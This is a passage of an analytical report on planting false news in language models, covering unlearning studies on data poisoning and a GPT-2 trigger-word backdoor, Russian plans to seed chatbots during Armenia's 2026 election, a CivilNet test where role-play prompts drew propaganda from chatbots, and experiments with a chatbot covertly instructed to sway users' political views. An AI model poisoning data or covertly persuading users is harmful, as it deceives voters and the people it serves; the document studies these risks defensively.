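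*Layer of Truth* concludes that the most strongly held false beliefs are the hardest to patch, but its results seem to contradict this. Patching tended to produce larger gains where the model had favored the false answer more strongly. In the three-billion-weight model, the correlation between the gain and the model's original preference for the true answer was −0.74. The strongest false beliefs may still have been harder to correct fully, since patching had a larger gap to close.

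Patching helps find where in a model a false answer takes over. It makes little sense as a repair, because it requires running a clean copy of the model on the same question, and anyone who has a clean copy can use its answer instead.

### What machine unlearning promises

Machine unlearning started largely as a way to honour privacy requests, in which a person asks a company to delete their data and the company has to remove its effect from a trained model. Write A(D) for the model that training procedure A produces from data D, and U for the documents to forget. The goal is

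unlearn(A(D), U) ≈ A(D without U).

Exact unlearning produces a model that is statistically indistinguishable from one that never saw the data to be removed. Retraining from scratch without that data does this by definition. A developer can also split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each, and retrain only the model whose part contained the data to be removed, but this gives up the advantages of one large model trained on everything. Approximate unlearning aims to get close to the retrained model with much less computation, usually with no proof that it has succeeded.

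One common approximate method is gradient ascent. Training normally adjusts the weights to make a text more probable, and gradient ascent adjusts them the opposite way for the planted text:

θ_new = θ + α · ∇L(planted text; θ),

where L is again the loss and α sets the size of the step. The danger is easy to see in the Holt case. Most words in a planted article are ordinary English, and many of its sentences about Holt may be true, so making the whole article improbable also damages things the model ought to keep.

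### A test with all the poison in hand

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight approximate unlearning methods under very favorable conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing power used for the original training. The researchers poisoned between 1.5 and 2.5 percent of the training data for two models: an image classifier and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights that they had trained to judge whether film reviews were positive.

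None of the methods consistently matched a model retrained without the poison. The table shows the results for the image classifier when 2.5 percent of its training data, or 1,250 images, was poison meant to lower its general accuracy.

| Treatment | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retrain without the poison | 89.2% |
| Continue training on the clean images | 86.7% |
| Train a copy to agree with the old model on clean images and differ on poisoned ones | 84.2% |
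| Continue training only the last layers, on clean images | 63.8% |
| Reset the last layers and train them again | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent on the poisoned images | 10%, the same as guessing |

Continued training on clean data looks effective against this attack, but the attack is the least like planted news. It lowers accuracy in general, so clean images of every kind help to counter it. When the poison targeted particular outputs, continued clean training typically failed, even though the classifier's overall accuracy held up. The researchers also planted a backdoor in GPT-2 that made the model give a chosen verdict on any review containing a particular word, such as "Disney". No method removed the backdoor while keeping the model as good as a retrained one.

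Pawelczyk and colleagues also showed that a common check on unlearning can indicate success when the unlearning has failed. The check tests whether the model still treats the deleted examples as familiar, and most of the methods passed. The researchers also ran a stricter test. They had added faint random noise to some of the training examples and kept a record of it, so they could measure whether the "unlearned" model still carried traces of that exact noise. Traces remained with every method. For planted news, the equivalent of the weaker check would be to see whether the model can still recite the false article. A model that can't recite it might still tell people that Holt took a bribe.

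*Position* (2026), a paper that criticizes loose use of the term "unlearning", makes a similar argument for using poison as a test. Poison affects behaviour indirectly, so it can reveal whether a method has removed the data's influence or only stopped the model from producing certain outputs. Someone asking about Holt mainly wants the chatbot to stop repeating the story, so the distinction matters less to them, but a suppressed claim can come back under a new wording or after the next update.

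Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. Poison moves the weights further than the same amount of ordinary data does, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. Poison also moves the weights in directions that clean data hardly affects, so more clean training doesn't move them back. The researchers confirmed both explanations only in very simple models. But the second fits planted news well, since a million honest pages about other subjects contain nothing to correct a model that connects Holt with a bribe.

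### Has unlearning improved since?

Later work has produced some encouraging results under narrow conditions. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies gradient ascent to models that summarize text. It takes at most 50 steps, each ten times smaller than in the original fine-tuning, and returns to an earlier copy of the model if the quality of its summaries falls below 95 percent of the starting level. Removing about 1,000 poisoned examples took 30 to 40 minutes on a single graphics card, which any company could afford, and caused almost no loss in quality. But the examples entered during fine-tuning on one task, where they are a much larger part of what the model learned than a few hundred web pages are in pretraining. The method also requires that the poisoned examples have already been detected.

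*RapidUn* (2025) uses a test design that would suit planted claims. It pairs each poisoned prompt with a clean answer, so that the model can learn a replacement for what is removed. It also holds out some variants of the triggers to check whether a repair extends to wordings that were not used to make it. A test of the Holt story would need the same precaution, with questions about "kickbacks" and "payments" as well as bribes.

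In image classifiers, how well removal works still depends heavily on the attack. *MUBox* (2025) compared removal methods on mislabelled images and on backdoors, assuming in both cases that the owner had found all the poisoned data. One method coped with 2,500 mislabelled images but lost accuracy on ordinary images with 5,000. A poisoner can also design data so that removing it takes more computation. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack in which deleting the planted examples raises an approximate method's estimated error above its permitted limit, so the owner has to retrain the model instead.

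None of these studies removed a false news claim that a large language model had learned in pretraining. So far, the evidence for using unlearning to remove planted news comes from work on image classifiers, small models and poison added late in training.

### When only part of the poison turns up

In practice a company will rarely find everything. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied what happens when it finds only a share

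α = poisoned examples found / all poisoned examples.

They poisoned image classifiers in two ways and varied α (unrelated to the step size above) from 10 to 100 percent. In one attack, a small white patch in the corner of an image acted as a trigger. In the other, they swapped the labels on half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs.

Even retraining from scratch failed with 80 percent of the poison removed. One of the datasets tested has 50,000 training images, of which 1 percent, or 500, were poisoned. Removing 80 percent of those left about 100, which was enough to plant the behaviour again. In privacy cases, retraining is the standard against which every other method is measured, because the company knows exactly whose data to delete. With poison, how well retraining works depends on how much of the poison the company finds. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*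 (2026) makes the same point and notes that the task gets harder as the identified share falls.

The result fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more to language models than their share of the training data. Suppose someone planted 2,000 documents to create a backdoor that needs only 250. A search that found 80 percent of them would leave 400, and the retrained model would still have the backdoor.

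Selective Synaptic Dampening did much better than retraining against the white-patch attack. It shrinks weights that matter a lot for the poisoned examples but little for the rest of the data. It removed the backdoor with only 10 percent of the poison identified, although the classifier's overall accuracy dropped significantly. It failed completely on the swapped labels, probably because confusing cats with dogs involves the same weights as telling them apart, while a white patch has little to do with recognizing objects and so uses largely separate weights. A false story about a real mayor is probably more like the swapped labels, because the model has to use what it has learned about Holt to tell it.

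Another approach uses the poison already found to look for the rest. *Delta-Influence* (2024) starts from as little as one affected example, traces the responsible training data with influence functions, and retrains the model without it. This suits a company that has received a complaint about one false answer. But the method was built for images, and influence functions have so far been unreliable at finding the sources of facts in language models.

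Goel and colleagues note that if only a small sample of the poison has been identified and the manipulation is subtle, learning theory suggests that no method may be able to find the rest. A news campaign is somewhat easier to deal with than an imperceptible pattern in a picture, because people can read the articles and search for their claims.

### Retraining, or going back to an earlier version

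Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, the model DFRLab tested, took about 31 million graphics-processor hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, repeating the run would cost roughly $60 million. Pawelczyk and colleagues limited their unlearning methods to a tenth of the training budget, which here would still be about $6 million. A company is unlikely to spend that much to correct a falsehood about one mayor, though it might remove the articles when it next trains a model.

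Going back to an earlier version can be much cheaper. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. If the false claim entered during a continual pretraining update, the developer can return to the checkpoint from before the update and run it again without the planted text. If the model's answer flipped abruptly, as in *Layer of Truth*, the right checkpoint would be fairly easy to find. If the answer changed only once, a developer with 1,000 checkpoints could find the change in about ten tests by testing the middle one, discarding half, and repeating. Rolling back also works for poison that came in through users' votes. OpenAI rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o, although the votes in that case were honest.

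Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't help much when the planted articles are in the original pretraining data. Developers normally shuffle that data, so the articles are spread across the whole run, and a checkpoint saved before any of them appeared would also come before most of the other text. Rollback also can't fix copies that others have already downloaded. Meta can release a corrected Llama, but it can't recall the old one.

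DFRLab's claim that a full retrain is the only fix is therefore wrong for text that arrived in an update or through votes. It is also too strong if a company only wants to stop its chatbot from repeating one known falsehood, since training on corrections will probably do that for most questions. It is closer to the truth when the falsehood was planted in pretraining and the company wants to be sure that all its effects are gone, because no method short of a full retrain has reliably achieved that. DFRLab also describes successful poisoning as the "permanent compromise" of a model, but companies replace their models often. The compromise lasts as long as they keep using the old base model, which can be well beyond the version in which somebody first noticed the problem.

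Retraining is less likely to work than the claim implies. Both unlearning and retraining start from a list of documents. A company that can't trace a false answer has no such list, and a keyword search would give it only a partial one. The deletion test by Sindlinger and colleagues suggests that even a complete list may not be enough, although many of the facts in that test were easy to guess from related text, unlike an invented bribe. Editing and corrective training have the advantage of requiring only the false claim, not its sources.

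Retraining on a newer crawl can also bring a falsehood back into a clean model. DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl and filtering out harmful material before training, which is much cheaper than any repair afterwards. But the number of Pravda pages in the archive has been growing quickly. If a company retrained on a newer crawl to remove one of the network's stories, it could easily take in more copies of that story than before. Taking the original page down doesn't fully solve this, because older releases of the archive keep their copies and other sites may have republished the text. The company would have to search every new crawl for the claim itself, however the latest copies word it.

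## Armenia's June 2026 election

In the year before Armenia's parliamentary election on June 7, 2026, Russian operators spread false stories about the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, who was moving the country away from Moscow and towards the European Union. Researchers usually have to infer such operators' aims from what they publish, but in this case they also have planning documents leaked from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm that the US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned for its part in Kremlin-directed disinformation.

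The 73 files date from May 2023 to April 2026 and include proposals, reports on finished operations, and screenshots of chats involving officials of Russia's presidential administration. The Fact Investigation Platform, an Armenian fact-checking outlet, reported on them first. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) followed in May. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation from June, focused on the plans for search engines and chatbots.

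Most of the files have no agency logo, and Laine and colleagues warn that it is often unclear whether the agency, the presidential administration or someone else wrote a particular document. But the files are probably genuine. Baker and Bengani used old internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the screenshots had existed, almost all at one Russian internet address that also appears in the documents. Another file contains previously unseen photographs of the pigs' heads that vandals left outside Paris mosques in September 2025, a crime for which a Serbian court convicted three men. Other plans, such as one to desecrate a monument to Charles de Gaulle, apparently never went ahead, so a proposal in the leak is good evidence that someone wanted to carry it out but doesn't show that it happened.

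### A second Wikipedia

One of the files, "Projects 2026", lists eight projects, including two "self-populating knowledge bases", one for Germany and one for Armenia. These are essentially copies of Wikipedia that the agency can edit. A separate proposal, which Baker and Bengani date to April 14 from its metadata, explains how the Armenian one would work. Editors would track which pages drew the most readers and insert their own material there. The site would also include invented stories about crimes by a leading politician. The planners expected 5,000 visitors a day within three months. Three months from the date of the proposal would have been five weeks after the election.

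The monthly targets were the same for both countries, according to the translation of *Projects 2026* on the blog of Khodorkovsky, an exiled Russian opponent of Putin. Staff were to edit 100 articles, promote edited articles in search engines 200 times through "behavioral factors", and "train" six AI platforms on them, with a target of "500 per month". These factors are signs of user interest, such as clicks on a search result, and promoters can fake them.

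Bloomberg summarized the last target as training six AI platforms a month, but the translated file lists six platforms and 500 unspecified items a month. Nobody outside OpenAI can train ChatGPT in the technical sense, so the planners may have meant conversations in which staff ask a chatbot about an edited article, give it the link and rate the answer. That would be about 83 conversations a month on each platform. The *LLM Hypnosis* attack needed only 200 planted votes, but it worked on a small model with few honest votes. The planners may also have included the number mainly to make the plan look good.

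The planned edits would have affected only a small part of each site. The Armenian database already held over 50,000 pages, so a year of editing at the planned rate would have changed 2.4 percent of them. The rest would have been ordinary Wikipedia text, which could help the site look real and draw search traffic.

A copied Wikipedia article with one altered paragraph is more likely to reach a chatbot through web search than through training data. The copy is nearly identical to the original, so developers' duplicate filters would probably remove it before training. A chatbot that searches the web may still use it if it ranks well in the results.

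| Project | What the planners wanted | What they said they had | What others confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference site for Armenia | 100 edited articles a month, 5,000 visitors a day | Over 50,000 pages | Three Wikipedia-style sites, later suspended |
| Reference site for Germany | 100 edited articles a month | Over 200,000 pages | No sites, since the plan doesn't name any |
| "Training" AI platforms | Six platforms, "500 per month" for each country | No results | Nothing |
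| The news site erevan.one | To turn Armenian voters in Russia against Pashinyan | A place in the agency's group of news sites | Business records that tie its owner to the agency |
| False story about a villa in Marseille | To discredit Pashinyan | 10.6 million views | The story and its spread, but not the number of views |

The three Armenian sites were registered in January and shared one IP address. One had a page on the Armenian diaspora that seems to be a copy of the Russian Wikipedia article with the references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union removed, a much smaller change than inventing a crime. The hosting company suspended the sites on June 9, two days after the vote, so they may have been online for the whole campaign.

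The translated plan has a goal of 50,000 pages in a single database, but JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia's hybrid attacks against Armenia* gives the goal as more than 50,000 clone websites. JAMnews also reports that the agency wanted ChatGPT and similar systems to give answers about politicians that fit the Kremlin's interests.

The leak shows that a Kremlin contractor set out to influence chatbots, which is much better evidence of intent than anyone has for the Pravda network. A different company, TigerWeb, is behind the Pravda sites, so the leak makes the same aim more plausible for Pravda but doesn't prove it.

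### Reports to the Kremlin

In June 2025 a fake French news site claimed that Pashinyan had bought a mansion in Marseille for €3.1 million. A user called "Edward Bernays", after a pioneer of public relations, later reported "success in Armenia" to Sofia Zakharova, the presidential administration official who oversaw the work. According to JAMnews, the user credited 17 agents with spreading the story and compared its 10.6 million views with 1.1 million for the articles that debunked it.

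Those views came from around the world, and the report doesn't show how many were from Armenian voters. Its writers also had a strong incentive to pick the largest number available. Alyukov and colleagues had argued that Russian operators exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and the leaked files fit that argument well. For example, the report on the pigs' heads ends with a long list of news articles about the attack, which it presents as proof that the operation worked.

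The villa story came from Storm-1516, a Russian operation that invents scandals, publishes them on fake news sites or in faked videos, and gets influencers to spread them. Researchers at gnidaproject are certain that the Storm-1516 team wrote the villa report (*Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*). If they are right, Storm-1516 and the Social Design Agency both answered to Zakharova, or at least coordinated with her.

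### What the operators published

Storm-1516 ran at least 45 campaigns against Armenia between June 2025 and June 2026, according to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026). In a sample of 15 campaigns, 475 posts on X drew 149.5 million views but only about 176,000 likes, replies and other interactions, or roughly one for every 850 views. Some of the people posting may have been paid. One pro-Trump user told CNN that a pro-Kremlin figure was paying $100 a post.

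Of the sampled posts, 91 percent were in English, and Armenian appeared in only two of the 15 campaigns. DFRLab concludes that the operation was mainly meant to change how the outside world saw Armenia. That is probably right for X, but other parts of the operation were in Armenian. In *Noise Without Effect*, Marinier and Châtelet (2026) identified 56 fake news sites aimed at Armenian readers. Between November 2025 and late May 2026, these sites published 37,370 articles, 94.9 percent of them duplicates. One article about the Armenian clergy appeared 837 times on 17 sites.

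Without the duplicates, about 1,900 articles remain, so the sites would add much less to a training corpus than they published. But even 1,900 articles could matter in a language with as little text as Armenian.

The operators used language models to write the false stories, rather carelessly. Six of the sites published the phrase "waiting for article text to rephrase and present as my own writing". Nine sites carried a total of 109 copies of a model's refusal to rewrite a text because it wasn't a journalistic article. On other sites, DFRLab found Russian words with Armenian endings in otherwise fluent articles, which suggests they were automatically translated from Russian. It also found the operators had taken over two lapsed Armenian domains, one of which had belonged to a travel company. Search engines tend to rank older domains higher, so this may have helped the stories reach both people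 and chatbots that search the web.

Other Russian operations also contributed. On May 13 and 14, 55 of the 56 sites published the same article accusing Pashinyan of "economic terrorism". It came from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, the sanctioned group whose claims Demos later tested on chatbots. The Pravda network published little in French. Over a month of Google searches, Marinier and Châtelet found only eleven articles about Pashinyan or the election on its French edition.

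### The result

Pashinyan won decisively, so the campaign failed to remove him. He was already the favourite in national polls. The false stories may still have reduced his margin, or increased it if Russian interference drove some voters to support him. The election result alone is not enough to tell whether either happened.

*Noise Without Effect* is therefore a misleading title. Marinier and Châtelet counted websites, articles and videos, which don't measure what voters believed. If Pashinyan had lost, the same counts would not have shown that fake news caused his defeat. To estimate the effect, researchers would have to compare the views of Armenians who saw the stories with those of similar people who didn't, ideally before and after the stories appeared. Experiments on persuasion, which the next section describes, are a better guide to how much a chatbot's answer can change a voter's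 views.

The election result is even weaker evidence of whether the plan to influence chatbots worked. The cloned Wikipedia had barely started, and its planners did not expect much traffic until after the vote. Much of the material on X was aimed at foreigners, who could not vote in Armenia.

### CivilNet's test

CivilNet, an Armenian news outlet, tested what chatbots had picked up from the campaign. For Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, its fact-checking unit chose seven false or manipulative narratives from before the election and put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude. It wrote a neutral question, a leading question and an instruction for each narrative, translated them into Armenian, Russian and English, and ran everything twice in new chats:

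4 chatbots × 7 narratives × 3 kinds of prompt × 3 languages × 2 runs = 504 answers.

Two language models scored each answer, and the fact-checkers reviewed the scores. Direct propaganda appeared in 7.2 percent of answers to neutral questions and 4.2 percent of answers to leading ones. When the prompt told the chatbot to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and to write an article based on the narrative, the rate was 53.3 percent.

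The last figure measures whether a chatbot follows an instruction. The user supplies the false claim and asks for an argument in its favour, which a model could write without having been trained on any Russian propaganda. To find out whether planted text made a difference, CivilNet would have needed a comparison, such as an equally false story about Armenia that nobody had published. If the chatbots argued for that story just as readily, the campaign did not affect the figure.

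The 53.3 percent still matters because it shows how easily a propagandist can get a chatbot to write articles. The operators of the 56 fake sites had evidently found a model that would write them. The refusal that ended up on nine of their sites was about the format of a text, and there is no sign that the propaganda prompted it.

Gemini produced direct propaganda in 36 percent of its answers, Grok in 19.8 percent, ChatGPT in 15.6 percent and Claude in 14.6 percent. These rates combine all three kinds of prompt, with 168 answers to each kind, so the instructions must have produced about 90 of the roughly 108 propaganda answers. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how willing each chatbot was to follow instructions, and it doesn't show which model had absorbed the most Russian text. Claude gave 18 of the 25 refusals, while Grok never refused.

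### Which rock stars?

Answers to neutral questions are the best guide to what an ordinary user would have read. Of the 12 wrong answers to these questions, 11 concerned one narrative, that foreign celebrities were criticising Pashinyan. On the other six narratives, the chatbots answered only one of 144 neutral questions wrongly, or 0.7 percent, so there is almost no sign that a year of campaigning on those narratives had affected the answers to such questions.

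It also explains why neutral questions appeared more dangerous than leading ones. The difference is only five answers, and without the celebrities the neutral questions would have done better than the full set of leading ones. Hovhannisyan and colleagues suggest that an obviously false premise makes a model answer more cautiously, which may still be true.

The celebrity story began in March 2026 with videos in which the rock musicians Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth appeared to criticise Pashinyan. CivilNet showed that the videos had been made from genuine footage of the two men. Months later, its fact-checkers asked the chatbots whether internationally renowned artists had criticised the prime minister, and 11 of 24 answers were a confident yes.

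If the chatbots had taken this from the planted videos, they would probably have named Mustaine or Filth, but Hovhannisyan and colleagues quote them naming other artists. Claude, answering in Russian, gave the Armenian-American singer Serj Tankian as the most telling example. Gemini named the musician Arto Tunçboyacıyan and the actress Sati Spivakova. CivilNet found no such criticism by any of the three. These look like guesses about which artists would have an opinion on Armenian politics, and a model could make them without any planted source.

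A data void probably made the guessing easier. Few reliable outlets have any reason to report that celebrities have not criticised Armenia's prime minister, and a fact-check of two faked videos doesn't establish whether any have. A chatbot therefore won't easily find a source for the answer "no". The chatbots may have invented their claims, with little available to contradict them.

Planting remains possible. The videos and the posts about them may have made the chatbot more likely to answer yes, even where it filled in the names itself. There may also have been other fakes, since the narrative covered Hollywood actors as well as rock stars. But the evidence for planting is weak, and it all comes from one neutral question asked in three languages.

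Some of the eleven answers may not have been wrong. Marinier and Châtelet cite a Carnegie Europe report that the nationalist wing of the Armenian diaspora, especially in the United States, was one of two forces leading the attack on Pashinyan. A well-known artist from that community could plausibly have criticised him. CivilNet found no such statement, which is good reason to doubt the specific names but doesn't prove that no renowned artist ever made one.

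To help separate the explanations, testers could ask whether famous artists have criticised the leader of a similar country where nobody has faked such videos. If the chatbots say yes about as often as they do for Armenia, they are inventing the answer. Testers could also repeat the Armenian question with web search off.

The test also can't show what the chatbots told voters, because CivilNet published it in September, more than three months after the election, and companies often change their models and search tools. The three Wikipedia-style sites were also offline by then, so a chatbot searching the live web probably couldn't have used them.

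### The files from Dougan's computers

On November 10, 2026, hackers published data from the devices of John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who had said in early 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. US and European authorities had already linked his employer, a think tank called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, to Storm-1516 and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

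*Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reports that the data confirm the think tank financed Dougan's work. In 2022 and 2023, his contact there, Yuri Khoroshevsky, regularly sent him proof of payment for running his fake news sites. Earlier media reports had identified Khoroshevsky as an officer in GRU Unit 29155, which carries out sabotage and political influence operations.

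The messages also include direct orders. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) recounts that in May 2022 the same officer asked Dougan to post two links about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia, and Dougan did so at once. He got very little for it. When he applied for a Russian residence permit that summer, he needed to show 165,000 rubles (just under $2,000) in a bank account, and a friend had to send him part of it.

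Correctiv, a German investigative outlet that saw the data before publication, checked samples against other records, and one person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in the data. The anonymous source who provided the leak says it is incomplete. The files can therefore show that certain payments happened, but something missing from them may still have happened.

The payment records don't show who paid for the campaign against Pashinyan, because they are from 2022 and 2023, and Storm-1516 began targeting Armenia in the spring of 2025. Dougan's part in that campaign is uncertain. DFRLab found that several of the fake sites shared a design theme, as sites in the network he is known for running often do. But gnidaproject found no clear evidence that he had operated Storm-1516's websites since 2025, though it recognised his voice in one of the operation's videos.

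The hacked data include a simulation of the program Dougan built to mass-produce articles with AI. Bernhard (2026) calls this program the heart of the campaign in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront"*. The US Treasury had earlier accused the GRU of helping to pay for an AI server and a network of 100 websites. Both are evidence that Storm-1516 used AI to write its stories, but not that it wrote them for chatbots to read. Dougan's public boast and the Social Design Agency's target of "training" six AI platforms remain more direct evidence on that point.

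## What planted answers do to voters, and who is responsible for them

The story of Anna Holt's bribe can be in a chatbot's weights or its search results without costing her a single vote. A voter has to ask about her, the chatbot has to give the false answer, the voter has to believe it, and the belief has to change the vote. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide political persuasion into a "receive" step and an "accept" step. A planted claim needs a longer chain:

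votes changed = voters × P(asks) × P(false answer | asks) × P(believes | false answer) × P(changes vote | believes).

Suppose Holt's city has 100,000 voters, and 8 percent of them use a chatbot for election information. A tenth of those people ask something that brings up the bribe, and the chatbot states it as fact 34 percent of the time. If half of the people who read that believe it, and a fifth of those who believe it decide not to vote for Holt, she loses about 27 votes. If every share except the 8 percent were twice as large, she would lose about 435. Only the 8 percent, which is from a national survey, and the 34 percent, which is Mistral's rate in the Global Disinformation Index's test of data voids, come from measurements.

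### Who asks

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 American adults in mid-October 2026, about three weeks before the midterm elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 percent were using chatbots for election information, mostly to learn about candidates or issues. That share is small, but it amounts to about 20 million people.

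Elections make up an even smaller share of what people discuss with chatbots. Anthropic analysed 250,000 US conversations with Claude from the last week of September, as cited in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. About 0.51 percent of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01 percent, or some 25 conversations. The two sources are compatible, since a person who asks a chatbot about a ballot once may use it for other things all year.

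The voters who do ask chatbots may be asking risky kinds of questions. Several told reporters for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that they relied on chatbots for minor races with thin news coverage, or to check viral claims, which are the subjects where data voids are most likely. One West Virginia voter went through the whole ballot with ChatGPT over several hours. On immigration, ChatGPT found less detailed material about the Democratic candidate for the Senate than about the Republican incumbent and, according to its reply, avoided assigning the Democrat generic party positions without evidence. That was the right way to handle a gap, but someone could have filled the gap with false material before the voter asked.

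Search summaries reach many more people than chatbots do. A Pew survey from August found that 15 percent of US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9 percent in 2025, according to the newsletter Plainspoke (2026). Far more, 77 percent, see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, according to *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026). The summaries did worse than the chatbots in NPR and NewsGuard's test of foreign falsehoods, and Google's summary appeared for all but three of the queries. Google's users cannot opt out. The Global Disinformation Index says that 60 percent of searches now end without a click on any result. So a voter who has never opened ChatGPT could still read about Holt's bribe at the top of a search page, and the 8 percent in the example is probably too low.

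Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users* (2026) reports an investigation by Insight News Media that found chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites, including RT and Sputnik, in the last quarter of 2025. That is about 100,000 a month from services with hundreds of millions of users. As a measure of exposure, the count leaves out people who read a claim in a chatbot's answer without clicking, and it presumably includes some who had asked for RT by name.

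### Eight weeks of hints and one argument

Velez and colleagues ran the most realistic test so far of whether a chatbot can change its users' political views. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and let them use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, they told the chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against each person's view.

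The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a ballot on basic income, those shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point shift is not distinguishable from zero.

The covert argument failed partly because people rarely saw it. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. Even after the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, 40 percent of the covert group never saw an argument.

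But rarity doesn't explain everything. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for the people who had received no argument, the estimate only doubled, to 0.068. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as others but didn't change their minds any more than they did. The covert passages were also short, with a median of 54 words in the sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while people in the covert group might have seen their last argument weeks before being measured.

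Chatbots' advantage seems to lie in longer arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and human persuaders try to change people's minds about ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters. The models were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity.

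The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and the AI models wrote 294. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The models' lead over humans in general was somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue. Both results suggest that a chatbot persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information. A campaign that planted a hundred varied articles about Holt would give the chatbot more to supply than one that planted a single sentence.

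In both experiments, the researchers told the chatbots to persuade people and measured opinions about policy. Neither experiment tested a planted falsehood. A chatbot that repeats planted news does so without being told to persuade anyone. It answers a user's question with a false fact, usually in a sentence or two. The 40 percent in the covert experiment is irrelevant here because the user raises the subject. The user may also have less reason to resist the claim, having no earlier opinion about whether Holt took a bribe. Velez and colleagues say that feeding a chatbot biased sources could have a larger effect than the instructions they used.

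### Believing a false fact

The closest test of how planted answers affect voters is in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. The chatbot was good at raising belief. The result is more relevant to news about an obscure politician because the participants were undecided, as almost everyone is about such news. But unlike a chatbot that only repeats planted news, this one tried to persuade people over several turns and could respond to each person's doubts.

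People sometimes misread a chatbot's answer. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people moved away from the AI's position in 19.3 percent of trials, often because they had misread it. Those who misunderstood the position moved away from it about 75 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for everyone else. So even a careful answer like Claude's on the village of Volnoye might leave some hurried readers believing Russia's claim.

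Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 57 percent of people who ever get news from chatbots say they see inaccurate information at least sometimes. Knowing that chatbots make mistakes may not help them much with a convincing falsehood, since only 29 percent find it easy to tell what is true, according to Plainspoke.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could invent a scandal about a fictional candidate, have a chatbot mention it in an otherwise ordinary answer, and compare people who read that answer with people who read the same answer without the scandal. They could adapt the format of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), in which an assistant defends an assigned answer to a question, right or wrong, in messages of at most 300 characters. The assistant would need to answer the question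 without arguing. The researchers should also ask participants how they would vote, and question them again a month later.

### From a belief to a vote

A voter can believe a damaging story and vote for the candidate anyway. During the 2016 US campaign, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people corrections of false statements by Donald Trump. The corrections made participants' beliefs more accurate but didn't change how they felt about Trump. A false claim may likewise have little effect on how voters feel about a well-known candidate, but it could have more effect for someone like Holt, about whom many voters know only one or two things.

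Chatbots can shift candidate preferences when used to persuade. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes US trials in which a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. The open conversation about basic income moved opinion by about 12 points, also on a 100-point scale. Opinions of presidential candidates seem harder to change than opinions of a policy most people rarely discuss, although the two experiments used different chatbots and people.

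Four points is still more than campaigns usually get. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in two experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Argyle et al. (2025) found that AI messages changed attitudes and stated support for candidates, but that interacting with the AI did not persuade people much more than a single generic message. If that is right, a false paragraph in an ordinary answer might do much of the damage a long argument could.

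### The midterms of November 2026

In September, before the midterms, Siskind (2026) wrote in *Russia’s AI Blueprint Exposes an Authoritarian Playbook* that the United States was "on track to be the next target this November". Lawfare notes, however, that after the previous presidential election several analyses called the fear of an AI-driven wave of misinformation overblown, since most falsehoods still came from simple video edits and memes. Lawfare itself considered what chatbots absorb and repeat a bigger threat than what they create.

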